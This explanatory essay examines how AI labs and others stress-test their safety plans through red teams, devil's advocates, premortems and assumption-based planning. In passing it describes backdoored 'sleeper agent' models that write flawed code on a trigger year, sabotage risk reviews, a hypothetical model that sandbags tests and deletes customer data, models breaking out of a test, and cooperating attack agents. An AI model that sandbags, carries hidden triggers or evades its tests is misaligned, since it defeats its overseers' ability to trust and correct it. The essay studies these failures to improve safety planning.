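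The group describes how this changed one of its own plans. While writing a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause before AI surpasses the best human programmers, it realised that a robust agreement would need technology for checking that each side was complying, and that much of this technology did not exist. So it added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop the technology, and changed its current policy priorities to match. The group is reporting on its own method, and the plan existed only on paper, but this is an unusually clear example of a plan being revised because a hidden assumption came to light.

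A lab could do the same with a promise to delay a release until its safeguards are ready. Asking what happens next would quickly raise the questions of whether engineers keep using the model during the delay and what the company does if a rival releases a similar one.

A policy needs only one plausible story in which it works to pass the test, so passing proves little. The AI Futures Project compares the story to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. The blueprint helps a client reject bad bids, but it isn't enough to win the contract. The project also warns that people who have written out a future in detail tend to overestimate its likelihood. Schoemaker thought scenario writers could put this bias to good use, but a single scenario leaves them without a rival story to balance it.

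Role-playing games deal with part of this problem by having several people write the story at once. In the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise, each participant pursues the goals of an assigned role, so rivals don't cooperate merely because a single writer's story requires it. In Intelligence Rising, a similar game, players lead AI companies and governments. Its organisers have drawn lessons from 43 sessions, but mostly from facilitators' observations, and a player's choices in an afternoon's game are weak evidence of what a company would do.

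Lang and Ramírez's more basic objection to war games is that nobody questions the setting in which players make their moves. Players can learn a great deal about the race to AGI from a game that begins with a few American and Chinese companies competing to build it. They are less likely to discover that the danger comes from somewhere else, such as a contractor's test environment with an open internet connection.

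After the summer's incidents, Blanchette and Vaast (2026) argued in *Cyber attacks?* that AI developers should stop relying on fixing each fault after it appears. They want companies to use any slowdown in AI development to build "anticipatory thinking" into testing and governance, so that staff look for unlikely but damaging failures in advance. This approach suits surprises like the cooperation between the agents that attacked Hugging Face. It would have helped less with OpenAI's missing monitors, unless an exercise had brought together the team that noticed the early signs and the leaders who resumed testing.

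## Do red teams and devil's advocates challenge the plan itself?

In a scenario exercise, the people responsible for a plan spend a day or so questioning it. An organisation can also give that job to someone else. AI companies have many employees and contractors whom they call red teamers, but most of them attack models rather than plans, and the plan around a model can be wrong even if every attack on the model fails.

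### Attacking a model and attacking a plan

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces red teaming from the Prussian army's war games in the early 19th century to the simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government during the Cold War. The Pentagon later set up a school at Fort Leavenworth that teaches officers and officials to challenge the assumptions in a plan. A red team of this kind might point out that a plan for defending a port works only if the enemy comes by sea.

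AI developers usually use "red teaming" to mean something narrower than challenging a plan. According to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024), the term often refers to testing a model's security, and increasingly to provoking the model into answers its developer doesn't want. OpenAI writes that its red teaming "aims to stress test specific safeguards". One goal in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is for the company's red team to get better at finding ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays for finding them.

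Red teaming is valuable, but someone has to choose which harms to test first. If a lab lists four dangers and its red team tests only those, the lab can learn a good deal about them and fix every weakness the team finds, yet learn nothing about a fifth. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) proposes that organisers state which threat an exercise probes and why they chose that vulnerability over others. To explain that choice, they would have to describe part of their default future.

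At the invented lab whose engineers used a new model for months before anyone tested it, a model red team would have started work in August and tried to make the model help with a cyberattack. A plan red team could have read the testing rule in March and asked who would be using the model until August.

### Which kind the labs report

Anthropic has published something close to a red team's attack on a plan. Its Alignment Stress-Testing team reviews the company's arguments that its models are safe enough. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, the team's leader calls it a "second line of defense". The team looks for flaws in the work of other staff, who test the models and build the safeguards.

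The clearest example is from October 2025, when Bowman, Wagner and colleagues argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's stress-testing team and METR, the independent evaluator, each wrote a critique, and Anthropic published both. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the internal reviewers had all the information that Bowman and colleagues had, and repeated many of the analyses themselves. Both sets of reviewers accepted the conclusion but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. Bowman and colleagues write that the drafting and the reviews led them to revise their threat models substantially. The process also supported changes to how Anthropic trains its models, meant to make their written reasoning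 more faithful and easier to monitor.

The report mostly concerned Claude Opus 4, which was already in public use. Its writers put completeness ahead of speed, so the reviews came too late to affect that release. The reviews also examined an argument about particular models, which is only part of the company's plan. A reviewer could agree with every line of such a report without asking whether rival companies would show restraint, or whether a contractor's test environment had an open internet connection.

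The stress-testing team also tests assumptions through experiments. It creates models that misbehave, much as medical researchers breed mice with a disease, and checks whether the company's methods would detect or fix the problem. In its "sleeper agents" research, models wrote dangerous flaws into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023. Training them to be helpful, honest and harmless did not remove this behaviour, which weakens any safety plan that relies on such training to correct a deceptive model. But the researchers had trained the behaviour in, so the experiment can't show how often it would arise by accident.

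OpenAI has taken some similar steps. It reports that outside assessors reviewed the methods and evidence behind some of its tests and found gaps that mattered for its decisions, and that it then addressed those gaps. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group of company leaders oversees the framework and recommends safeguards. These leaders may well be critical, but their job is to run the plan, not to attack it. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one kind in August, after its models had broken out of a test, while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework.

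### What experiments say about assigned critics

Researchers have compared several ways of organising disagreement in a group. In devil's advocacy, somebody criticises a proposal and the group revises it. In dialectical inquiry, one subgroup writes down its proposal and the assumptions behind it, a second builds a rival proposal on opposite assumptions, and the two debate. Consensus groups simply talk until they agree.

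Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) had groups of students solve a business case using devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or consensus. The devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry groups both produced better recommendations and assumptions than the consensus groups. Dialectical inquiry also produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy, perhaps because people had to write their assumptions down before they could reverse them. But the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their decisions more readily and were more eager to keep working together. This may help explain why organisations that adopt a devil's advocate find it easy to let the practice lapse.

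Part of the benefit seems to come from making better use of what members already know. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) found that groups using either conflict method produced significantly better recommendations and assumptions than their members' individual average, while consensus groups did not. The individual average is a fairly low standard. If four managers working alone would produce plans that score 3, 5, 5 and 7 out of 10, a group that scores 6 has beaten the average but would have done better to adopt the best member's plan, if it could have identified that plan.

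The wider literature is less consistent. Many experiments compared devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry with an "expert" approach, in which people receive an unchallenged staff recommendation. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, from 1984, noted that earlier studies of both methods had produced conflicting results. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that devil's advocacy improved on the expert approach, but the results for dialectical inquiry were less conclusive. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, a later paper by Valacich and Schwenk, summarised past research more favourably, stating that both methods improved group performance.

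Student groups are a poor substitute for a company's board. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, came closer by studying rising middle managers who worked on strategic planning, and the conflict methods did better there too. So the effect probably doesn't depend on inexperience. But this was still a laboratory study, and nobody's budget or promotion depended on the answer. A director who attacks the chief executive's plan has to keep working with her afterward, and none of the students faced anything like Nokia's table-pounding executives. The experiments suggest that assigning someone to criticize a plan improves a group's reasoning when people can speak freely, but they can't show whether the role would protect that person in a company where people are afraid.

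### Why sincere dissent does more

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared sincere dissenters, who argued against a group because they disagreed with it, with devil's advocates, who had been told to argue against it. An earlier experiment had suggested that a devil's advocate mostly prompts others to think of more support for what they already believe. In the 2001 study, sincere dissenters stimulated more and better thinking than devil's advocates did. This held whether the others knew that the advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, knew that the advocate disagreed with it, or didn't know the advocate's view.

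An assigned critic might persuade fewer people partly because he would object whatever the evidence. Suppose a general thinks there is a 2% chance of an attack this month. One officer has orders to argue that an attack is likely. He would do so in any month, so the fact that he has done so shouldn't change the general's estimate. Another officer writes a warning only when she is worried. Say she would write one in 60% of the months before an attack and in 5% of other months. Her warning should raise the general's estimate to about 20% (0.012 ÷ 0.061), even if it contains the same sentences as the first officer's.

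The first officer's paper is still worth reading, because its arguments may include a fact the general missed. But a busy reader who knows the writer had to disagree has an easy excuse to skip it.

### Israel's office for the contrary case

After the surprise attack of 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a small permanent unit to challenge its own assessments, as the Agranat Commission had recommended. The unit's name, Ipcha Mistabra, is an Aramaic phrase that means roughly "the opposite is more likely". It probably inspired the "tenth man" in the film *World War Z*, who has to disagree whenever nine colleagues agree, though *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* describes the film's version as partly fictional.

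The unit weakened over the following decades. Bar (2024) writes in *7 October* that it ended up with fewer officers and a lower-ranking commander, and that it had lost its relevance by October 2023. The Cipher Brief reports that only a handful of staff remained.

Even so, the unit's head gave four warnings in the three weeks before the Hamas attack of 7 October, according to a report by Israel's Channel 12 relayed in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He sent two of them in writing in late September to all the senior decision-makers in the army and the government. He disputed the common view of Hamas and said that the group could soon start a confrontation. The Cipher Brief also describes two written assessments that September and says he also argued that Hamas's worldview had changed.

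The account deserves some caution because it relies on a television report, and after a disaster people have a motive to leak the papers in which they were right. A "confrontation" could also have meant several days of rocket fire, which Israel had faced many times, rather than an invasion. An office that produces 40 contrary papers a year will probably have one that looks prophetic after any surprise. To judge the warnings fairly, one would need to know how many earlier ones came to nothing, and how often the unit's head wrote to the whole leadership twice in a month. If he rarely did, his readers had good reason to take notice.

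It is also hard to say whether the office was useless. It existed for about 50 years, and any failures it prevented by improving estimates would not be well known. Its decline fits Betts's prediction that a permanent devil's advocate becomes a ritual, but this is only one case, and the staff cuts alone might have weakened the office.

### A war game that the red team won too early

Millennium Challenge 2002 was an American military exercise with a red team that was supposed to be free to win. The US Joint Forces Command (USJFCOM) ran it in July and August 2002 with more than 13,500 personnel at 25 locations, combining live forces with computer simulation. It cost $250 million, according to the National Security Archive (2024). The command wanted to assess its own new concept of "rapid decisive operations", in which American forces would use superior information to defeat an enemy quickly.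 The scenario was set in the Persian Gulf in 2007. Paul Van Riper, a Marine lieutenant general, led the opposing side (Red) against the American side (Blue).

Blue sent Red an ultimatum with a deadline, so Van Riper knew roughly when to expect an attack and struck first. He defeated the simulated naval force in ten minutes, partly by using commercial ships. His report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024, suggests that Blue could have anticipated the attack. Red had rehearsed it the day before with about two-thirds of the aircraft, and Blue had noted in its own intelligence summary that Red seemed to be training for a simultaneous strike on a valuable American target.

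Van Riper's account of what happened next is messier than the common one, in which the organisers restarted the exercise. He says a retired naval officer judged that Blue's losses included major warships and four amphibious ships, but the controllers ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. By his account, the controllers worked backwards from the smallest fleet with which Blue could continue.

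The controllers restricted Red more and more as the exercise continued. Red already couldn't start major attacks between nine at night and nine in the morning. From 29 July the exercise director sent orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff, so Blue no longer faced an opponent who could think and adapt. When Blue concluded that it didn't have enough strength to take four islands, the controllers had Red's troops on two of them surrender. Blue also failed to find Red's commander, so the controllers gave Blue his location every day until his scheduled death on 9 August.

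Some of this had ordinary causes. Thousands of real troops had aircraft and training grounds booked, and they would have learned little by going home in the first week. The controllers said they lacked the staff to run full operations at night. Some corrections also made the simulation more realistic. A fault in it had prevented Blue's missiles from shooting down one type of enemy missile, so the naval expert took one cruiser off his list of losses. Van Riper was hardly neutral and called the exercise "rigged", but he graded each restriction by how much it affected the test and marked several as minor.

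Giving Blue its ships back was defensible, but what happened afterwards should not have been treated as a test of the concept. A better design would have recorded the first result as a finding and then started a separate training exercise with a new fleet. *Six Rules for Wargaming* (Anderson and Dilegge, 2015), co-written by a former member of the red team, says that teachers use Millennium Challenge as an example of how not to run a war game, and that the command's credibility never recovered.

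The plan's wording had already made failure difficult. Van Riper quotes the command's definition of success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept. Nobody had listed abandoning the concept as a possible result. A safety review has the same weakness if its only possible outcomes are approval and approval with changes.

### What a challenge needs

A challenge seems more likely to change a plan when the critic really disagrees, knows what the planners know, has a reader with the power to act, and has some protection against routine dismissal. The evidence for these four conditions is uneven.

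Real disagreement has the best support because experiments have tested it directly. Assigned criticism generally works better than none, and sincere dissent seems to work better still, though fewer studies have compared those two and none of them involved real boards. This suggests looking for someone who already thinks the plan is wrong before appointing someone to pretend. Unlike a devil's advocate, Anthropic's stress-testing team is free to agree, so its agreement carries some information, but its members work for the company they are judging. METR, which has no financial relationship with Anthropic, also endorsed the conclusion of the October 2025 report. But it thought the company's February 2026 case on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion.

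The argument for access to information is mostly common sense, as the laboratory studies weren't designed to test it. When METR (2026) reviewed a later sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave it five passages missing from the public version, a draft of the internal team's critique, and answers to more than two dozen questions. But access isn't sufficient. In Millennium Challenge, Blue's database described how Red's commander avoided electronic communications, yet Blue still planned as if he would switch to mobile and satellite phones once it destroyed his network.

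The evidence that a critic needs a powerful reader comes only from case histories, and they suggest that power may not be enough. The head of Israel's unit wrote to every senior decision-maker, and it made no visible difference. In Millennium Challenge, the people who could act on Red's success worked for the command that had developed the concept. So a critic probably needs a reader who can change the plan and doesn't have too much invested in it. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, internal criticism of a risk report goes to the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy, who decide whether to approve the report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can elect some of the directors, receive the criticism only after that approval. But if the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' models being dangerous anyway, the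 board and the trust must approve the report themselves.

Protection from routine dismissal has the same kind of support, from two cases that people study because they went badly. Nobody abolished the critic in either case, but Israel's unit shrank and the controllers kept changing Red's rules. Small changes in wording can therefore matter. In February 2026 Anthropic's policy promised that "separate internal reviewers" would give comprehensive feedback on each risk report. In April Anthropic changed this to a promise to seek comprehensive internal feedback, without saying the reviewers would be separate, and described that month's changes as mostly clarifications. Later in April it also gave the trust the power to request an outside review. The stress-testing team may well carry on as before, but the policy would now allow Anthropic to get this feedback from people who helped write the report.

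## Do premortems find failures that ordinary planning misses?

An organisation can neglect an official critic, as Israel's military did with its devil's advocate unit. A premortem avoids this by making everyone a critic for an hour or two, including the people who wrote the plan. They imagine the plan has already failed and write down why. This takes less time than a scenario exercise and needs no permanent staff.

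### How a premortem works

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the method with his colleagues. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes these steps:

1. The team hears a briefing on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone independently writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons they would normally keep to themselves for fear of being impolitic.
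4. The leader asks each person to read out one reason, starting with the project manager. Everyone gives a different one, and they continue until they have recorded them all.
5. After the session, the project manager reviews the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), a report by contractors at US nuclear sites, forbids talking while participants write, because the most vocal people would otherwise steer everyone else. When the plan is revised, Process Excellence Network, a site for managers, advises dealing with the two or three most worrying items first and holding another meeting about the rest.

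Premortems might work for two reasons. One is that people search harder for causes when they treat failure as certain. Someone asked "What might go wrong?" can answer "Not much", but someone told that the project failed has to explain why. The other is that the task makes dissent acceptable. Critics usually risk looking disloyal, but in a premortem, Klein says, "you're pulling in the same direction as everyone else".

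In one of Klein's examples, a team was planning to give military air-campaign planners some new algorithms. During the premortem, a member who had said nothing in the long kickoff meeting wrote that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster version but had been reluctant to mention it. The kickoff meeting had brought out neither the problem nor the solution, though someone on the project knew about each.

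### The 30% claim

In his article, Klein cites a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington and writes that imagining that an event has already happened increases people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%. Many guides to the premortem repeat some version of this claim. EFCOG's version is that the ability to identify risks increases "by up to 30%".

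Mitchell and her colleagues' experiment did not show that premortems find failures that ordinary planning misses. Collins points out in *The premortem* that it compared people who imagined that an event had certainly happened with people who considered that it might happen. The first group gave about 30% more reasons, but nobody assessed the quality of those reasons, so the experiment couldn't show that any of them were correct. The extra reasons might include the one that makes a project fail, or they might all be far-fetched.

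Later researchers tested the premortem itself, measuring whether people think of more reasons a plan might fail, whether they become less confident and, less often, whether they make better decisions. The evidence is strongest for lower confidence and weakest for better decisions.

### More reasons, and sometimes better ones

A premortem doesn't always produce more reasons a plan might fail than simply asking people to imagine the worst case. Two experiments at Michigan Technological University compared these methods. The premortem produced more reasons when 82 people evaluated a complex plan that was new to them, but only about as many when 72 people evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task. In both experiments, the two methods led people to different kinds of reasons.

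The best evidence on quality comes from a 2016 trial by Gallop and Bischoff, which Collins describes. They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave them a plan for adding a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had only a contact fuse. Each team had 45 minutes to find risks and recommend changes, using either a premortem or brainstorming. Senior academics scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible, and recommended more effective changes.

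The torpedo plan came from a real project that had run into serious problems its planners missed, and the premortem teams were better at identifying these too. This is the most direct evidence that premortems find failures that ordinary planning misses, though it comes from about 20 teams and one historical case. The silent writing may also explain part of the result. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) cites a meta-analysis in which people brainstorming in groups produced fewer unique ideas than people working alone. If the brainstorming teams talked from the start, the premortem teams had an advantage unrelated to imagining failure.

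EFCOG's report has more data but no comparison group. It covers 39 premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site that identified an average of 32 risks each in about three hours. Of the 425 risks that reached the projects' official registers, 313 (74%) came from premortems, and the rest came from later reviews of each part of a project.

The premortem went first, so its 74% includes easy risks that the review would also have found. Suppose a project has 100 risks and either method alone would find 64% of them. The premortem finds 64, and the review then finds 64% of the remaining 36, or 23. The premortem accounts for 64 of the 87 risks found, or 74%, even though the two methods are equally good.

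### Lower confidence

In Veinott, Klein and Wiggins's *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (2010), 178 university students assessed a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic under one of five conditions, including a premortem, listing pros and cons, and listing only cons. According to Collins, the premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as either list. The students then thought of solutions, and confidence rose most in the premortem group.

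Keysor and colleagues found a similar drop in confidence. They showed 53 students an email telling them to change their passwords within five days after a possible security breach. Students who imagined this plan had failed lost more confidence in it than those who imagined it had succeeded or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, doing the premortem alone or in a group made no significant difference to confidence.

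Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) proposes judging such techniques by calibration, meaning how well people's confidence matches their accuracy. If a plan has a 60% chance of working, a fall in a team's confidence from 90% to 70% improves its calibration, but a fall from 60% to 40% worsens it. The students in both experiments evaluated plans only on paper, so nobody could tell whether their lower confidence was more accurate.

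The rebound in the 2010 experiment is another reason for caution. A team that has just written down 15 solutions may feel that it has already dealt with the problems.

### Better decisions

The most encouraging result comes from a field trial with 52 US Army cadets, also at Michigan Technological University. Teams completed six timed exercises, half with a short premortem and half with the standard military method of checking a plan. With the premortem, they committed fewer fouls, showed less fixation, and took no longer to plan or carry out the exercises. But teams in a field exercise learn within minutes whether their plan works, while a safety plan may go untested for years.

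Other trials found little effect on what people did. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot with 2,345 people, who predicted basketball playoffs, played fantasy football, set health goals or solved anagrams. Those who did a premortem became less confident, but they were no more likely than the others to try to improve their results, for instance by doing research or changing a prediction. They also blamed more of their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck.

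*Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams with a total of 68 members on a year-long project. The teams identified an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to deal with them. Many of the reasons concerned excessive complexity, such as too many levels, but few teams simplified their games.

*People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, 2000) found that people who wrote pessimistic accounts of how a task might go disregarded those accounts when predicting their finishing times.

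### A premortem on a safety framework

Suppose the invented lab from earlier expands its rule about cyberattack tests into a full safety framework. The framework also covers help with biological weapons, and it requires any model over a threshold to have filters on its answers and tighter security around its files before release. The lab still tests each model only in the last four weeks before its public release.

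In December 2026, the head of security asks a dozen employees to imagine that it is December 2027, everyone followed every rule in the framework, and serious harm still occurred. The condition that everyone followed the rules is an addition to Klein's procedure, and it makes the employees look for faults in the rules themselves. Without it, several of them would write that somebody skipped a test, and the team would respond with a reminder to follow the rules.

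| What happened | Inside or outside the framework? | What the team would change |
|---|---|---|
| A novice got help with a pathogen by spreading innocent-looking questions over many accounts | Inside: biological weapons | Look for patterns across accounts |
| Criminals gave the model better hacking tools than the testers had used | Inside: cyberattack | Test with the best available tools and leave a wider margin |
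| Thieves stole the model's files and removed its safeguards | Inside: security | Tighten security before testing starts |
| Engineers used the model for months before anyone tested it, and it deleted customers' data | Outside: the rules begin at public release | Test before wide internal use |
| The model recognised the tests and did badly on purpose | Outside: the framework takes scores at face value | Compare test scores with the model's ordinary work |
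| An update that users liked encouraged vulnerable people to act rashly | Outside: not a listed danger | Add a test, and let its owner hold an update |
| Thousands of companies' agents ran on the model, made the same mistake at once and stopped payments | Outside: testers examine one copy at a time | Test many copies together |
| A rival released a similar model without safeguards, and criminals used it | Outside: the framework covers only the lab's own models | Help likely victims to prepare, and agree how to warn them |

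The team can't do all of this at once, so it might start with the untested internal use and the deliberately low scores. The framework's safeguards depend on a test score, so they are of little use if the score comes too late or is wrong. The lab would then test a model when training ends in March, instead of in August. Engineers would wait four weeks for a tool they want, and somebody senior would have to agree to the delay.

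The second change is harder. If the model writes good attack code at work but fails at similar tasks in tests, the team has a reason to distrust the score. If it does badly in both, the team still can't be sure the score is right, because the model may never have needed the ability at work.

### What a group that shares a default future can't imagine

This list is easier to write in 2026 than it would have been in 2024, because OpenAI has since described agents that caused harm before release and an update that encouraged people to act rashly. A similar team in 2024 might have listed mostly outsiders misusing a chatbot.

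Psychologists have some evidence for this limit. Kane, Van Boven and McGraw (2012), in *Prototypical prospection*, suggest that people tend to imagine a future event as a typical example of its kind. *Backward planning*, a study of how people predict completion times, describes imagined scenarios as simplified, with a few central features and little peripheral detail. A premortem tells people that the plan failed, but this doesn't necessarily change which failures they consider typical.

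A larger group may not find more causes of failure. If ten people each have an independent 10% chance of thinking of a particular cause, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them will (1 − 0.9^10). But if they would all miss it because they share an assumption about the future, adding ninety colleagues who share that assumption won't help.

A premortem therefore seems more likely to draw out what staff already know but have not used than to reveal failures nobody has imagined. OpenAI staff had been discussing sycophancy before the GPT-4o update, and a premortem would have given them an obvious occasion to write it down. A premortem would probably not have revealed emergent misalignment, which even experts failed to predict.

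Teams can also discard the most useful answers. Blaming outside causes is a mistake for a fantasy football player who should be studying the injury list, but a plan's unexamined assumptions are often about outside events. A guide from the Alliance for Decision Education tells teams to discard any scenario they can't control, such as a natural disaster. Following that advice, the invented lab would cross out the rival's model, even though it could prepare for one it couldn't prevent.

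One remedy is to invite outsiders. EFCOG recommends adding "wild card" members, people with broad experience and no direct connection to the project, but its report doesn't compare premortems with and without them. Outsiders make secrecy harder, though. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who used premortems in the US government, warn that a leak could undermine support for a strategy. They therefore worked quietly in a trusted group and kept no written record. A lab would have similar worries about a document listing the ways it might cause a disaster. It could compromise by inviting its own staff from customer support or contractor management, who see parts of the company that its researchers don't.

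Another remedy is to prescribe several types of failure. The leader could run the exercise three times, announcing first that the harm came a year earlier than anyone expected, then that no test had detected it, and finally that it began where nobody was testing. The evidence for this is indirect. At Savannah River, the later reviews used lists of topics and found 112 risks that had not come from the premortems, though by then the teams also knew more about their projects. The Michigan experiments show that changing the question changes the kinds of reasons people give, but not that it helps them overcome an assumption they all share. A lab could easily test this by giving half of a team the single announcement and the other half all three, then comparing how many causes on each list fall outside the lab's framework.

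## Can a lab write down its assumptions and notice when they fail?

A premortem produces a list of possible failures but doesn't require anyone to watch for them afterwards. Assumption-Based Planning, which RAND researchers developed while helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead, includes this monitoring. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) divides the method into five steps: find a plan's assumptions, pick out those that matter and could fail, choose signs that would show them failing, act to keep them true, and prepare in case they fail anyway. The method checks an existing plan and doesn't produce a new one.

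### The five steps

In this method, an assumption is a statement about the future that underlies a plan. Few organisations write down all their assumptions, so planners have to infer the rest from documents and interviews. Dewar and colleagues suggest looking for places where the plan makes a choice. For example, an army that says it will stress offensive operations must expect attacking to work better than defending. A plan to train the best soldiers reveals little, because no army would plan to train the worst. Likewise, if a lab says it will start building stronger safeguards when a model gets close to a capability threshold, it must expect to finish them before the model reaches that threshold.

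The RAND team studied a 1990 draft of the Army's doctrine, its official account of how it would fight. The team and the draft's writers agreed on a list of 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and eight implicit.

The next step is to find assumptions that are both load-bearing, meaning that their failure would force a large change of plan, and vulnerable, meaning that something plausible could break them within the planning period. The Army had spent much effort and money preparing to fight alongside other countries' forces, but it would have operated in much the same way without them, so the assumption that it would have allies wasn't load-bearing. The assumption that its long-range weapons would work was load-bearing, but the draft never stated it. Of the examples Dewar and colleagues list, only the unstated assumptions were arguably load-bearing.

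To find out what might break the assumptions, the team asked 16 experts to imagine waking from a 30-year sleep. The experts could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before they had to guess what the Army was now for. People in that position ask only about things they think might have changed. One question was whether the United States still acted as the world's policeman.

A signpost is an event or measurement that clearly shows an assumption becoming weaker or stronger, and it should be hard to fake. A rival's demonstration of a way to defeat American guided weapons would be a good signpost, since planners know roughly how long a technology takes to get from a demonstration to the battlefield. The team found no single event that would show the United States giving up its role as policeman. Each peacekeeping mission that the United Nations took on instead would be only weak evidence.

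The last two steps are shaping actions, which help to keep an assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. Dewar's 2002 book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, gives the example of a person with an unreliable car who has planned a romantic dinner. Taking the car to a garage beforehand is a shaping action, and asking to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedging action.

Shell used both signposts and hedges when considering an expensive platform for the Troll gas field, according to an account by Peter Schwartz that Dewar and colleagues retell. The price of gas depended partly on an informal European limit on Soviet imports, which might end if the Soviet Union opened up to the West. Shell's planners listed the politicians and economists who might lead such a change, including Mikhail Gorbachev. Meanwhile, the company worked to make the platform cheaper and declined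 to buy other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices later collapsed, it bought reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier.

No organisation can take every action its planners think of. Dewar and colleagues decide which ones can wait by asking how soon the assumption could fail, how much warning there would be, and how long the action would take to work. If the warning would come too late for the action to work in time, planners should consider acting now.

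### Will the safeguards be ready in time?

Labs assume that their safeguards will be ready before a model crosses a capability threshold, and their plans depend on this. If the safeguards are not ready by then, a lab has to either hold the model back or use it without adequate protection.

The time left can be estimated with a short formula. Suppose the threshold is *b* times the model's current ability, and ability doubles every *d* months. The number of doublings still to come is log₂(*b*), so:

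months left = *d* × log₂(*b*)

In this invented example, the threshold is four times the current ability, so two doublings remain. If ability doubles every four months, the lab has eight months, and a safeguard that takes six months to build will be ready two months early. If the doubling time falls to two months, the lab has only four months, and the safeguard will be two months late.

A natural signpost would be the model's distance from the threshold. With a doubling time of four months, the lab has to start building when the model reaches about 35% of the threshold (2^(−6/4)), so it might adopt 35% as its trigger. But this trigger is right only while the doubling time stays at four months. At two months, the lab would have to start at 12.5% (2^(−6/2)). The lab could also watch the doubling time itself. Suppose the doubling time falls from four months to two on 1 January, when the model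 is at a sixteenth of the threshold:

| Date | Ability as a share of the threshold | Months left | What the lab notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 6.25% | 8 | Nothing yet |
| 1 March | 12.5% | 6 | Ability has doubled in two months instead of four |
| 1 May | 25% | 4 | |
| 1 June | 35% | 3 | The model has reached the 35% trigger |
| 1 September | 100% | 0 | The model has reached the threshold |

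A lab that watches the doubling time finds out on 1 March, just early enough to finish the safeguard. If it watched only the distance, it would find out three months later, with half the time it needs.

Watching the doubling time can mislead a lab, because the estimate is sensitive to errors in the tests. At the old pace, ability would grow by 41% in two months. If the January score were 15% too low and the March score 20% too high, ability would seem to have doubled. Estimates of real progress can be at least this uncertain. Different analyses of Anthropic's models put their rate of improvement at 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. A lab that started with a doubling time of four months and was two doublings from the threshold would have 7.3 months at the low end of that range and 2.8 at the high end, so it couldn't tell whether six months was enough. The first response to a shorter doubling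 time should therefore be a step that takes little effort, such as beginning the design work or repeating the test.

The formula also needs a measure on which "twice as able" means something, such as the length of task that a model can complete. A two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task, but a test score of 80% doesn't show twice the ability of a score of 40%. Even with a suitable measure, a doubling time gives no warning of a sudden jump.

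As a shaping action, the lab could put more engineers on the safeguard so that it takes four months, or train its next model more slowly. As a hedge, it could practise restricting a model to a small, monitored group in case the safeguard is late.

Someone also has to compare these figures. The people who test models would know the doubling time, and the security engineers would know how long a safeguard takes, but neither group could tell from its own figures that the lab was running late. Dewar and colleagues advise planners to name who should monitor each signpost, which may be an organisation other than their own. Here, the head of security could recalculate each month how much time is left, and start the work whenever it fell below eight months.

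Labs have published parts of such a scheme. Google DeepMind lists five assumptions behind its safety plan and explains what would follow if some of them failed. Anthropic's threshold for a doubled pace of progress is close to a signpost on the doubling time, and the company can count the threshold as met based on what it expects. Outsiders would find it hard to do the lead-time calculation because, as Stelling and colleagues found, companies often promise to develop safeguards without specifying them in advance. It is unclear whether any lab has matched each of its assumptions with a signpost, a person to watch it and a planned response.

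### Other ways to keep track of an assumption

Intelligence analysts use a key assumptions check, in which they write down the assumptions behind a judgment and question each one. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, by Artner, Girven and Bruce, gives the example of a CIA assessment that challenged a widely held view. Its analysts identified four assumptions behind the view. For each assumption, they weighed the evidence on both sides, noted what they didn't know, worked out what would follow if it was wrong, and asked whether it had once been true but no longer was.

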